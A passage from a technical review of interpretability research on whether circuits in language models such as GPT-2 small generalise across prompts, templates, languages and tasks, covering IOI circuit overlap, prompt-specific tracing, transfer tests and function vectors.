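In Wang and colleagues' circuit, a node is a head at one particular token position, and the whole circuit makes up only 1.1% of all such pairs. The heads that detect repetition belong to it only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in an ordinary IOI sentence. On a DoubleIO prompt, this has the following effect:

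1. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads can detect a repetition at the second "Mary" as well as at the second "John".
2. The S-inhibition heads read from both places, so the signal they send to the name movers counts partly against "Mary".
3. To run the circuit alone, researchers overwrite every head at every position outside it. This erases the signal at the second "Mary" and keeps the one at the second "John".
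4. The S-inhibition heads now receive a repetition signal only for "John". The name movers avoid "John" and raise the logit of "Mary" by a wide margin.

The ablation therefore removes the difficulty that the new prompts were meant to create. The circuit can detect only one of the repeated names, so it can still follow the rule of discarding repeated names.

This also explains why faithfulness rises so steeply. Between standard and TripleIO prompts, the circuit's score barely changes, while the model's score, which is the denominator, falls by almost two-thirds. The circuit's absolute error grows from 0.37 on standard prompts to 0.60 on DoubleIO and 1.95 on TripleIO. The circuit generalises perfectly if the only test is whether it still picks "Mary", but it becomes a worse account of what GPT-2 small does with every extra mention, because it leaves out the signals that make the model less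 certain.

### New circuits for the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit on each type of prompt separately, instead of assuming the original circuit still applied. Both new circuits contained all the nodes of the original. The overlap in edges was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, reusing all its components and mechanisms and adding only some input edges.

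For these prompts, the claim about components is well supported, because a fresh search would be unlikely to find all 26 original heads again by chance. The added edges also make sense, since a circuit that handles a second repeated name needs a way to receive information about it.

The claim about mechanisms is harder to establish from these overlaps, because two circuits can share an edge and pass different information along it. The new prompts also keep the original sentence and add mentions of Mary, so they test the effect of a distraction, which may be a milder change than rewording the sentence. The edge overlap was lower with two extra mentions than with one, but with only two data points, it isn't clear how far it would fall if the text changed more.

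### Mary in the name of a park

In August 2026, a contributor to an online forum tested prompts that repeated Mary's name in a less prominent position, following the pattern "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". Each prompt had a matching control with a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs.

The extra "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.84 across pairs. The model gave the correct name the higher logit on 95.4% of control prompts and 94.5% of test prompts, a difference of about one prompt in 128. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.38 for the average drop. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger because the pairs reuse the same few templates and names.

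Some of the circuit's heads responded to the park's name. At the second "Mary", the duplicate-token heads gave the first "Mary" an average of 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention, compared with almost none in the control. But the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to read from the second "John". One didn't shift at all, and two shifted noticeably towards the park's name but still attended clearly more to "John". The name movers still attended mainly to Mary.

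The experimenter concludes only that detecting a repeated name isn't enough on its own to suppress that name substantially. They used no patching and don't claim to know how the result fits Wang and colleagues' account of what drives the S-inhibition heads. They also ask readers whether the post's interpretation of the original prediction is correct.

The drop of 0.23 is a tenth of the 2.32 that Wang and colleagues found, although both tests added a single mention of Mary. In "Mary had a good day", Mary is the subject of a clause, as John is when he gives something away, while in "Mary Park" her name only labels a place. The S-inhibition heads may read mainly from repeated names that are subjects. If so, the model follows a rule somewhere between the two given above, suppressing repeated names but doing so much more strongly when they are subjects, as the giver is. The two tests also used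 different sentences and put the name in different places, and either difference could account for part of the gap. Patching the S-inhibition heads' output from a park prompt into its control would at least show how much of the 0.23 drop passes through them.

### Tracing the circuit of a single prompt

The circuits described so far each summarise many prompts, which could hide differences between prompts. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for every prompt. They use a method called ACC++ (from "attention-causal communication") to identify why each head attended where it did. The method uses activations from a single run of the model, without a second prompt or patching.

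Franco and colleagues multiply a head's query and key matrices together and break the result into pairs of directions with singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. Before softmax and apart from a fixed scale, the score between the current position t and an earlier position j is:

score = Σₖ σₖ (xₜ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Here xₜ and xⱼ are the residual streams at the two positions, uₖ and vₖ are a pair of directions, and σₖ is the strength of that pair. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs, and each works as a separate channel. The score for "Mary" rises if the stream at "to" points along uₖ and the stream at "Mary" points along the matching vₖ. Each stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the score also splits into one part for each component and channel. A signal is the part of one component's output that lies along one of these directions.

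The researchers next look for the few signals that caused the head to attend to a particular word. They use integrated gradients to give each signal a share of the credit for the attention weight. They then remove signals, starting with the one with the most credit, until the weight falls below a cutoff. For IOI, the cutoff is 2.5 times the weight the word would get if the head spread its attention evenly. With 15 tokens to read from, that is 2.5/15, or about 0.17.

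The credit takes into account that words compete for attention. Suppose a head can attend only to "Mary" and "John". A signal that raises the score for "Mary" by 2 and a signal that lowers the score for "John" by 2 change the attention weights in the same way, so they get the same credit. A signal that raises both scores by 2 leaves the weights unchanged and gets no credit.

To build a circuit, Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the correct name's logit. For each attention head among them, they find the signals that determine where it attends, trace those signals to the components that wrote them, and repeat back to the earliest layers. This takes 5 to 10 seconds per prompt for GPT-2 small.

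Removing a signal in this procedure changes only a recalculated attention weight, so the trace alone doesn't show that the answer would change. The researchers checked this separately by suppressing or strengthening signals while the model was running. This affected IOI performance more than doing the same to random signals.

The cutoff also matters, because a lower one gives larger circuits. Franco and colleagues picked a single value for each task from the spread of attention weights, and say that the effect of this choice in other settings is unclear.

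### Name order in one model, wording in another

The test set had 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of the two name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings. The researchers traced every prompt that a model answered correctly. They then compared the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index, and grouped them by repeatedly merging the most similar ones.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for each name order. Pythia-160M has a similar size and design, but its circuits grouped mainly by wording and showed little sign of a split by name order. Gemma 2 2B's circuits separated only weakly by name order. Pairs of its circuits from the same template were hardly more alike than pairs from the whole set, so the model may be sensitive to finer details than name order or wording.

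The groups were most distinct when Franco and colleagues compared channels as well as edges. A circuit in GPT-2 small can contain up to 156 components (heads and MLP blocks), 10,296 edges between them, and 658,944 combinations of an edge and a channel. Comparing only components or only edges gave less distinct groups, so a study that lists only heads could miss much of the difference between two templates.

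However, distinct groups can differ only slightly. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for a sentence about two people "working at" a place with one for a sentence about two people "commuting to" a place. Most signals had a close match at the same head in the other circuit, with only the names and objects changed. One difference was that head 4.5 also acted on the final "to" in the commuting sentence, which contains "to" twice. They suggest that the head helps identify which "to" introduces the recipient. Any sentence with an extra "to" might need this step, so circuits could group by wording even though the main route to the answer is the same.

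These results may also explain some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in EAP-IG's circuits. Franco and colleagues suggest that circuits can change between samples when the model uses different circuits for different groups of prompts, since the proportions of those groups vary from sample to sample. This could explain only part of the variation, because changing the method's settings also changed the circuits.

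### One head, two kinds of signal

Franco and colleagues compared the name orders in GPT-2 small using one representative circuit for each, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its group. Outside layer 0, 18 heads receive signals in the ABBA circuit and 21 in the BABA circuit, and 11 heads are in both (a Jaccard index of 0.39). The shared heads include three of the four S-inhibition heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) and two of the three name movers (9.9 and 10.0). The third name mover, 9.6, is only in the BABA circuit. Each circuit comes from a single prompt, so some of the difference may be variation between prompts with the same name order.

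Some heads receive nearly the same signals in the ABBA and BABA circuits. Head 5.9, an induction head, is the clearest example. In other cases, one head seems to replace another. For example, the signals to the query of head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely match those to the query of head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit.

Head 9.9 copies the correct name in both circuits, but its inputs differ. The query signals for the two name orders have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. The key signals have a cosine similarity close to zero.

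The BABA example is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues' automatic labelling describes as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match leads head 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In the ABBA example, the right answer, "Justin", comes before "Daniel", so the second-item signal doesn't fit. Early heads instead mark "Justin" with more general signals about its place in a structure, and head 8.6 writes a signal about words that repeat or mirror an earlier element. Franco and colleagues conclude that the model recognises parallel structures in more than one way, and that this explains the two groups of circuits.

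That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a different mechanism. The position signal from the S-inhibition heads points to the first "John", which is the second name in ABBA sentences and the first in BABA sentences, so the signal must differ between them even if the same mechanism produces it. A negative cosine similarity in the query of head 9.9 is about what one would expect if a single variable has the value "second" for ABBA and "first" for BABA.

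The heads that mark "Kelly" are better evidence of two mechanisms, since no heads in the ABBA circuit do quite the same job. But some difference is unavoidable, because the activations at "Justin" can't depend on whether another name follows. The model can mark a name as the second of a pair only when it is second, so it needs some other way to identify a name that comes first.

The descriptions of the signals are also approximate. A language model wrote each one after reading the 40 short passages that scored highest for that signal. A judge model then used the description to tell 20 of these passages from 20 random ones. Its median accuracy for GPT-2 small was 70%, where guessing would give 50%, and 63% of the signals passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 60% and 31%. Franco and colleagues warn that their way of choosing passages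 favours signals that directly support attention to a word, and may miss the role of signals that suppress competing words. This matters for IOI because the S-inhibition heads are supposed to suppress attention to the repeated name.

### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese. They traced 800 prompts, balanced over the four languages, four wordings and both name orders, in Gemma 2 2B and the multilingual model mGPT. Mostly the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the circuits grouped by language when the comparison included channels. Franco and colleagues conclude that the models reuse components across languages, while the signals are often specific to one language.

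The signals may differ partly because words such as "gave" and "donné" have different embeddings, so the early layers process different vectors even if the later steps are identical. Name order also affected the grouping in mGPT but not in Gemma. Similarly, with English prompts, name order had mattered in GPT-2 small but only weakly in Gemma.

In Gemma, the average distance between two languages' circuits correlated strongly with how much the languages differ in syntax and ancestry. It didn't correlate significantly with four other measures, including differences in sounds and geography. The four languages give only six pairs, three between English and a Romance language and three between Romance languages. The correlation could therefore mean little more than that English differs from the other three.

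On one translation prompt, Gemma added heads to a circuit it already used. The prompt contained an English sentence about receiving a book and a card, then its French translation, cut off just before the word for "card". Gemma gave "carte" a probability of 0.99, compared with about 0.08 without the English sentence. Many of the signals matched those in its circuit for completing the English sentence alone. The added heads included 18.6 and 19.1, which attended from the French article to the English word "card".

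### Which kinds of generalisation hold

There is good evidence that the most important heads in GPT-2 small stay the same across these changes. All the original heads appear again when Mary's name repeats, and most of the S-inhibition heads and name movers appear in the representative circuits for both name orders. The evidence is weaker for the supporting heads in earlier layers, because those two circuits share fewer than half of their heads overall.

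The connections largely carry over when the prompt adds mentions of Mary. It is less clear how well they carry over between name orders, because different heads can do similar work and Franco and colleagues don't report an edge overlap to compare with the 92% and 85%. ACC++ also defines an edge by the signals that cause attention, so its edges differ from those Nainani and colleagues counted.

The signals passed between heads generalise least. Even swapping the two names in an IOI sentence, about the smallest change one can make, changes what head 9.9 receives. A head's output may therefore have a different effect when moved to another prompt. For example, an S-inhibition head's output from an ABBA sentence can point the name movers to the wrong name in a BABA sentence, although the head does the same job in both.

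The three-step algorithm is probably too simple, since it predicts failure where GPT-2 small usually succeeds. But the model need not solve the task in an entirely new way for each prompt. The evidence fits better with a stable set of later heads that copy one name and avoid another, using whatever clues the sentence offers about which name to copy. Even these later heads might change under larger changes to the prompt. The 15 wordings don't test this because they all keep the same active sentence structure, whereas Rai and colleagues include passive versions in their transfer tests.

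## How often does a circuit found on one template hold on another?

If a model handles active and passive sentences the same way, a circuit found on one kind should also reproduce the model's behaviour on the other. Rai and colleagues ran this test on 32 prompt types from four tasks. In their passive version of IOI, the sentence ends with "John was given a drink by", and the right answer is still "Mary".

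### 136 pairs of prompt types

The researchers compared pairs of prompt types that differ in only one respect, such as the number of people, the sentence structure, or the use of letters in place of names. For each type, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit. They measured that circuit's faithfulness on 200 new prompts of its own type and on 200 of the other type. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

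A transfer from type A to type B fails if A's circuit does clearly worse on B's prompts than B's own circuit does:

shortfall = faithfulness of B's circuit on B − faithfulness of A's circuit on B

A circuit counted as clearly worse if its shortfall in faithfulness exceeded 95% of the differences that arose from resampling the test prompts. To get these differences, the researchers resampled the prompts twice, measured the difference between the two faithfulness scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The typical threshold was 0.056.

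| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity-binding prompts list which item is in which box and then ask what one box contains. Sequence-completion prompts repeat a list of names and stop before the end. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way.

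Changing active sentences to passive ones made little difference to the scores. In Llama, the circuits for ABBA, BABA and passive prompts all scored between 0.85 and 1.02 on one another's prompts. In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit scored 0.85 on both its own prompts and passive ones.

Replacing names with letters hurt transfer more, and was the only change that made it fail in both directions in all three models. The prompt becomes "When Person X and Person Y went to the store, Person X gave a drink to Person", with the answer "Y". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. One possible reason is that "Person" has already appeared three times, each time followed by a letter, so induction heads could find the candidates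 directly.

The position of the answer can matter even more. In one set of entity-binding prompts, the list always had eight items, and only the position of the requested item changed. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth item scored 0.93 on questions about that item, but the circuit for the first item scored 0.27 on them. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) Circuits for positions further apart also shared fewer edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

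### What a failed transfer can mean

According to Rai and colleagues, a one-way transfer suggests either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. But it can also happen because one circuit is better than the other. In Qwen, the circuit for three-item lists scored only 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for six other list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on those prompts. All six pairs that include the three-item circuit count as one-way transfers, but the most likely explanation is that the search found a poor circuit for three items. The noise threshold doesn't rule this out, because it accounts for variation in the test prompts but not for how the circuit would differ if the search used a new set of 600 prompts.

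The criterion also treats a higher score as better, even above 1, the score that matches the full model. On questions about the third item, Qwen's third-item circuit scored 1.08 and its eighth-item circuit scored 0.96. This counts as a failed transfer, although 0.96 is closer to the full model's behaviour. If it counted as a success, this pair would move from "neither way" to "one way".

The researchers regard the seven pairs that fail in both directions as the best evidence of different mechanisms, but some of these pairs are weaker evidence than others. One exceeds the threshold in its weaker direction by only 0.006. The three pairs that swap names for letters are more convincing, with shortfalls of 0.08 to 0.27 against thresholds of 0.03 to 0.06. Their transferred circuits still kept between 0.56 and 0.79 of the model's behaviour, so the two mechanisms in each pair probably have a lot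 in common.

### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

A circuit can also score well on every template while combining several mechanisms. To show this, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
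|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither task's circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit, which is the same size, works on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It therefore looks like a combination of the two circuits rather than a new mechanism for both tasks. Llama has about a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has room for this combination.

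An uneven mixture can also work. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found using 30% IOI prompts and 70% sequence completion prompts achieved 88% of a dedicated IOI circuit's faithfulness on IOI. Mixing doesn't always work, though. With plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the circuit for mixed addition and entity-binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

An average score could hide differences between templates even within one task. For example, if researchers average scores over 15 IOI templates and find a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9, they can't tell from that score whether the model has one way of finding the name or several.

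### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by how the model seems to process them, then finding a circuit for each group. They use EAP-IG to score every edge on each prompt separately. For each prompt, they mark the smallest set of edges that makes up 99% of the total score, then compress the list of marked and unmarked edges to 20 numbers. They then use k-means clustering to group prompts with similar numbers.

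The clustering worked well on mixtures of tasks. For GPT-2 small, the IOI and sequence-completion prompts fell into seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. The four IOI clusters partly matched the types of IOI prompt.

Results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs of types with no transfer in either direction, the clusters mostly kept the two types apart. But the clusters' circuits clearly worked on different types in only four of the seven, and the same was true of random groups of prompts in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also told the algorithm how many types there were, which someone studying a new dataset wouldn't know. They treat the clusters only as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism.

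### A circuit for every prompt

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher also used their method CEAP to score edges prompt by prompt, on 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks (subject-verb agreement, IOI and naming a later year) in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. They then chose a circuit size for which the average error (the distance of the faithfulness score from 1) was below 0.2, and compared every pair of prompts.

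The clearest result was for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that templates activate different circuits, and they report the same pattern for all three tasks in both models.

The evidence for the other two tasks is less clear. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits didn't reach the target error even with 6,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, so differences between them may partly reflect how incomplete they are. For the later-year task, the paper lists only one sentence frame, about an event that lasted from one year to another, so any groups would have to come from different nouns or years rather than from rewording.

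The agreement templates also differ in more than wording. In nine of the 15 sentence frames, the noun that controls the verb comes before the last word, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", so the model has to carry the information that "senators" is plural to the last position. In the other six, the controlling noun is the last word, as in "The teachers the parent", so no head has to move that information. This difference might be what separates the two groups. If so, the near-zero overlap would show that the model uses different edges when it has to move the information than when the information is already in place. It would be little evidence about the overlap between two sentences that both require the move.

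#### Sparse models

A model with fewer connections might have to use the same circuit for several templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this on small models that other researchers had trained on code with most weights fixed at zero. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the other was to continue correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. The circuits contained about 5.2% of edges.

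The best comparison is between an ordinary model and a sparse one of similar quality, in which about 97% of the weights are zero. On the quotation-mark task, the average Jaccard index between circuits from different templates was 0.37 in the ordinary model and 0.31 in the sparse one. On the Python task, it was 0.39 in both. Among the sparse models, reducing the number of non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the index from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation-mark task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the Python task.

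But the overlap between the two tasks rose by a similar amount. The researchers therefore suspect that very sparse models may use the same parts for unrelated tasks, without merging their methods for a single task.

These results don't support sparsity as a solution, but they are much less extreme than the result for agreement. An index between 0.31 and 0.45 is more than ten times what chance would give, so circuits for different code templates share many edges.

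### Is a complete task circuit out of reach?

These experiments are the basis for the argument, mentioned earlier, that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are too many possible templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher add that nobody can reliably predict what changing a task's circuit will do on an untested template.

The argument depends on new templates continuing to require new edges. The agreement result is evidence against this, because 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version, produced only two groups. If the next frame also belongs to one of those groups, it would add little to the circuit. Researchers could test this by adding templates one at a time, in random order, and counting the new edges each one needs. A count that falls towards zero would suggest that a complete circuit is possible, while a steady count would support the argument. None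 of the paper's experiments measures this.

A single circuit could also cover all the templates, even if different templates have different circuits. The mixed-task experiments show that one circuit can be faithful to two tasks even when the circuit found for each task is useless on the other. In the extreme case, the whole model is a complete circuit for everything it does. But it may not be possible to find a complete circuit that is small enough to explain and describes only one method.

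Wu, Tonin and Cevher also argue that a model with several circuits for a task is inefficient. They reason that a person can do the task with one procedure, so the model must have learned redundant ones, which better training might merge. That doesn't follow if the templates require different steps. For example, a model needs to carry number information across a sentence only when the noun is far away.

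The warning about unseen templates is sound regardless of the paper's other arguments, since success on tested templates can't guarantee success on others. The paper's main example of failure is less conclusive. The researchers applied the circuit for the "senators" sentence to "The teachers the parent", though the two prompts' circuits overlapped little (Jaccard index 0.13). In the full model, the probability of singular verbs was 0.12 higher than that of plural verbs. With the borrowed circuit, it was 0.22 lower, and the researchers conclude that the circuit shifted the model's predictions in the wrong direction.

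But in this test, every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb. A circuit that did nothing would leave the model preferring the plural. The result therefore shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not that it did the opposite of what the researchers intended. Telling these apart would require the model's score on the corrupted prompt, which the paper doesn't give.

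### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

Li and Subramani compared individual prompts too, but counted components instead of edges. Their measure of consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit (its top 10% of components) that also belongs to the task's circuit (the components that recur on at least half of the prompts):

reuse = average of (components in both circuits / components in the prompt's circuit)

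With EAP-IG, the median over all models and tasks was 88.6% when the components were heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons inside MLP blocks. With RelP, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%.

The 88.6% counts MLP blocks as well as attention heads. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit contains 24 components. On every task, at least 20 of those 24 were MLP blocks on average. If all 24 were, any two prompts would have to share at least 22 components, or 92%, because there are only 26 blocks to choose from. High reuse is therefore almost guaranteed in this model. The Llama and Qwen circuits contain many more heads, but Li and Subramani don't report reuse for heads alone.

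Their prompts also vary less than those in the transfer tests. For example, all the addition prompts have the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =". High reuse here means that the same components matter when the numbers change, which is a much weaker result than finding that they still matter when the wording changes.

In the ablations described earlier, circuits of heads and MLP blocks were barely specific to their tasks. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits of neurons, this gap was 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP. Neurons therefore distinguish tasks well, even though few recur from prompt to prompt.

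In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads) were in the circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attended to the start-of-text token. Another, head 15.18, put 47% of its attention on the names in IOI and 34% on the digits in addition problems. So a head can be shared across tasks and still attend to the relevant words in each one.

A component can also recur across prompts because the prompts share a template. Li and Subramani repeated part of the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in the residual stream. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the shared features encode the template and that the features that select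 the name differ between prompts. The second test removed at least four times as many features, which probably explains some of the gap. The results are still a good reason not to assume that the most consistent parts carry the answer.

### When shared heads suggest a shared method

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from shared components. They compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. A typical Colored Objects prompt gives one solved example, then describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

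They traced both circuits backwards from the answer by path patching. In Colored Objects, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" appears twice. Content gatherer heads, named after those in Chinchilla, bring this information to the last position, and mover heads then copy a colour. The main difference between the tasks is that repetition marks the right object in Colored Objects but the wrong name in IOI.

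The two circuits had 25 heads in common. The IOI circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover, while the Colored Objects circuit had three content gatherers instead. The 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues report is therefore a Jaccard index, the 25 shared heads divided by the 32 heads found in either circuit. Random sets of the same size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.04.

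Li and Subramani object that studies of this kind don't show whether tasks share a component because they share a method or because every task needs it. This is a fair criticism of overlap figures in general, but Merullo and colleagues partly address it with two comparison tasks. Only 3 of the 18 components in their circuit for naming a later year were also in the IOI circuit. In their circuit for naming capital cities, 4 of the 16 were, and all 4 were mover heads. On the same scale as the 0.78, these overlaps are about 0.07 and 0.10. Most of the 25 shared heads are therefore not needed by every task, although this conclusion rests on only two comparison tasks, both of which rely heavily on MLP blocks.

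An intervention gives better evidence that the heads work together in the same way. GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced them and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy to 93.7% with no new errors. Forcing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

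The researchers had to supply the right answer themselves to choose which colours to suppress. The experiment therefore shows that the mover heads respond to the inhibition heads in both tasks, but not that the model normally uses this connection to name colours.

The overlap was smaller in larger models. IOI and Colored Objects shared five of their top ten heads by direct effect in GPT-2 Large, and none in GPT-2 XL. However, five of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads had the same function in Colored Objects, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover, though they ranked below the top ten there. Two tasks can therefore have entirely different top heads even when some of those heads have the same function in both.

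### Why the overlap figures differ

These studies report overlaps from almost 0 to almost 90%, but they don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Units | What it compares | Share of units kept | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | heads | circuits for two tasks | about 7% | 0.78 |
| Li and Subramani | heads and MLP blocks | each prompt's circuit with its task's circuit | 10% | 88.6% (reuse) |
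| Li and Subramani | neurons | each prompt's circuit with its task's circuit | 10% | 3.9% (reuse) |
| Rai and colleagues | edges | circuits for two types of prompt | 5% | 0.45 to 0.55 (medians) |
| Wu, Tonin and Cevher | edges | circuits for two prompts from different template groups | enough for a low error | almost 0 |

Counting edges usually gives a lower overlap than counting heads, because two circuits can share an edge only if they share the heads at both ends. Suppose two circuits have ten heads each, share eight of them, and contain every possible edge between their heads. The Jaccard index for heads is 8/12, or 0.67. Each circuit has 45 edges, and they share 28, so the index for edges is 28/62, or 0.45.

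Averaging edge scores over prompts raises the overlap between the circuits found on two datasets. Edges that matter on every prompt rank highest in both, while edges that matter on only some prompts get middling averages in both. Comparing individual prompts preserves the differences between them, but also keeps more of the noise in each score.

Circuit size also affects measured overlap, because larger circuits share more units by chance. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen fraction p of the units, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.03 for circuits with 5% of the units and 0.18 for circuits with 30%. When Li and Subramani raised their cutoff from 10% to 30%, the median reuse for heads and MLP blocks rose from 88.6% to 98.0%.

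Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer. In the 136-pair test, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an index of 0.36, yet each was as faithful on the other task's prompts as that task's own circuit.

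Most published overlaps are far above a random baseline, which is the easiest to beat. A more useful baseline, as with rankings of heads, is the overlap between two circuits found on separate prompts from the same template. Rai and colleagues report 0.58 for this, so their medians of 0.54 and 0.55 look almost as high as they could be. But that figure doesn't apply to every task and model. In Llama, two of the circuits for ABBA, BABA and passive prompts had an overlap index of 0.86, so the same-template baseline for those prompts is probably much higher than 0.58.

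High overlaps also need a comparison with unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for different tasks have an average index of 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their components. This makes 88.6% reuse within a task much less impressive than it would be if circuits for different tasks shared nothing, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 0.78 from Merullo and colleagues is more convincing, because their unrelated tasks scored about 0.1 or less. It still lacks a same-template baseline, which would show how many of the seven unshared heads would change if they searched again with new IOI prompts.

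## Can a head's output be moved into another prompt and still do its job?

Moving a head's output into another prompt tests generalisation more strictly than checking whether the same head matters in both prompts. The head has to matter in the second prompt, and later components there have to be able to use the vector it produced in the first. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small matter for both name orders but can fail this test, because their position signals differ between the two orders.

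### Vectors that carry a task

The best-known successes come from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their tasks are simple mappings, such as from a word to its opposite or from a country to its capital. Each prompt gives ten solved examples and then a new word. Nothing in the prompt names the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that bring this information to the last position:

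1. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts.
2. They made prompts with the answers shuffled among the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They averaged this rise over all tasks and kept the heads with the largest values.

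In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, they kept ten. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Todd and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. They tested only words that the model got right with ten correct examples. These are the average accuracies over six tasks:

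| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one word, so the vector can't contain the answer to the new question. It encodes which task to do, and later layers produce the answer. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which fits this explanation. Direct logit attribution could therefore easily miss these heads.

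The vectors also worked in reworded prompts, though less reliably. Across 20 other formats with no examples, adding the vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 percentage points. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of x, I usually", GPT-J produced the opposite of x within five tokens 61.1% of the time with the vector and never without it.

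### How these heads differ from induction heads

Function-vector heads and induction heads both use earlier examples, but they are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the top 2% of heads of each type in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two lists had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5–15% in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so the two properties are related.

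Ablation is complicated because removing induction heads can also remove heads that help carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated the top induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy on prompts with ten examples. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

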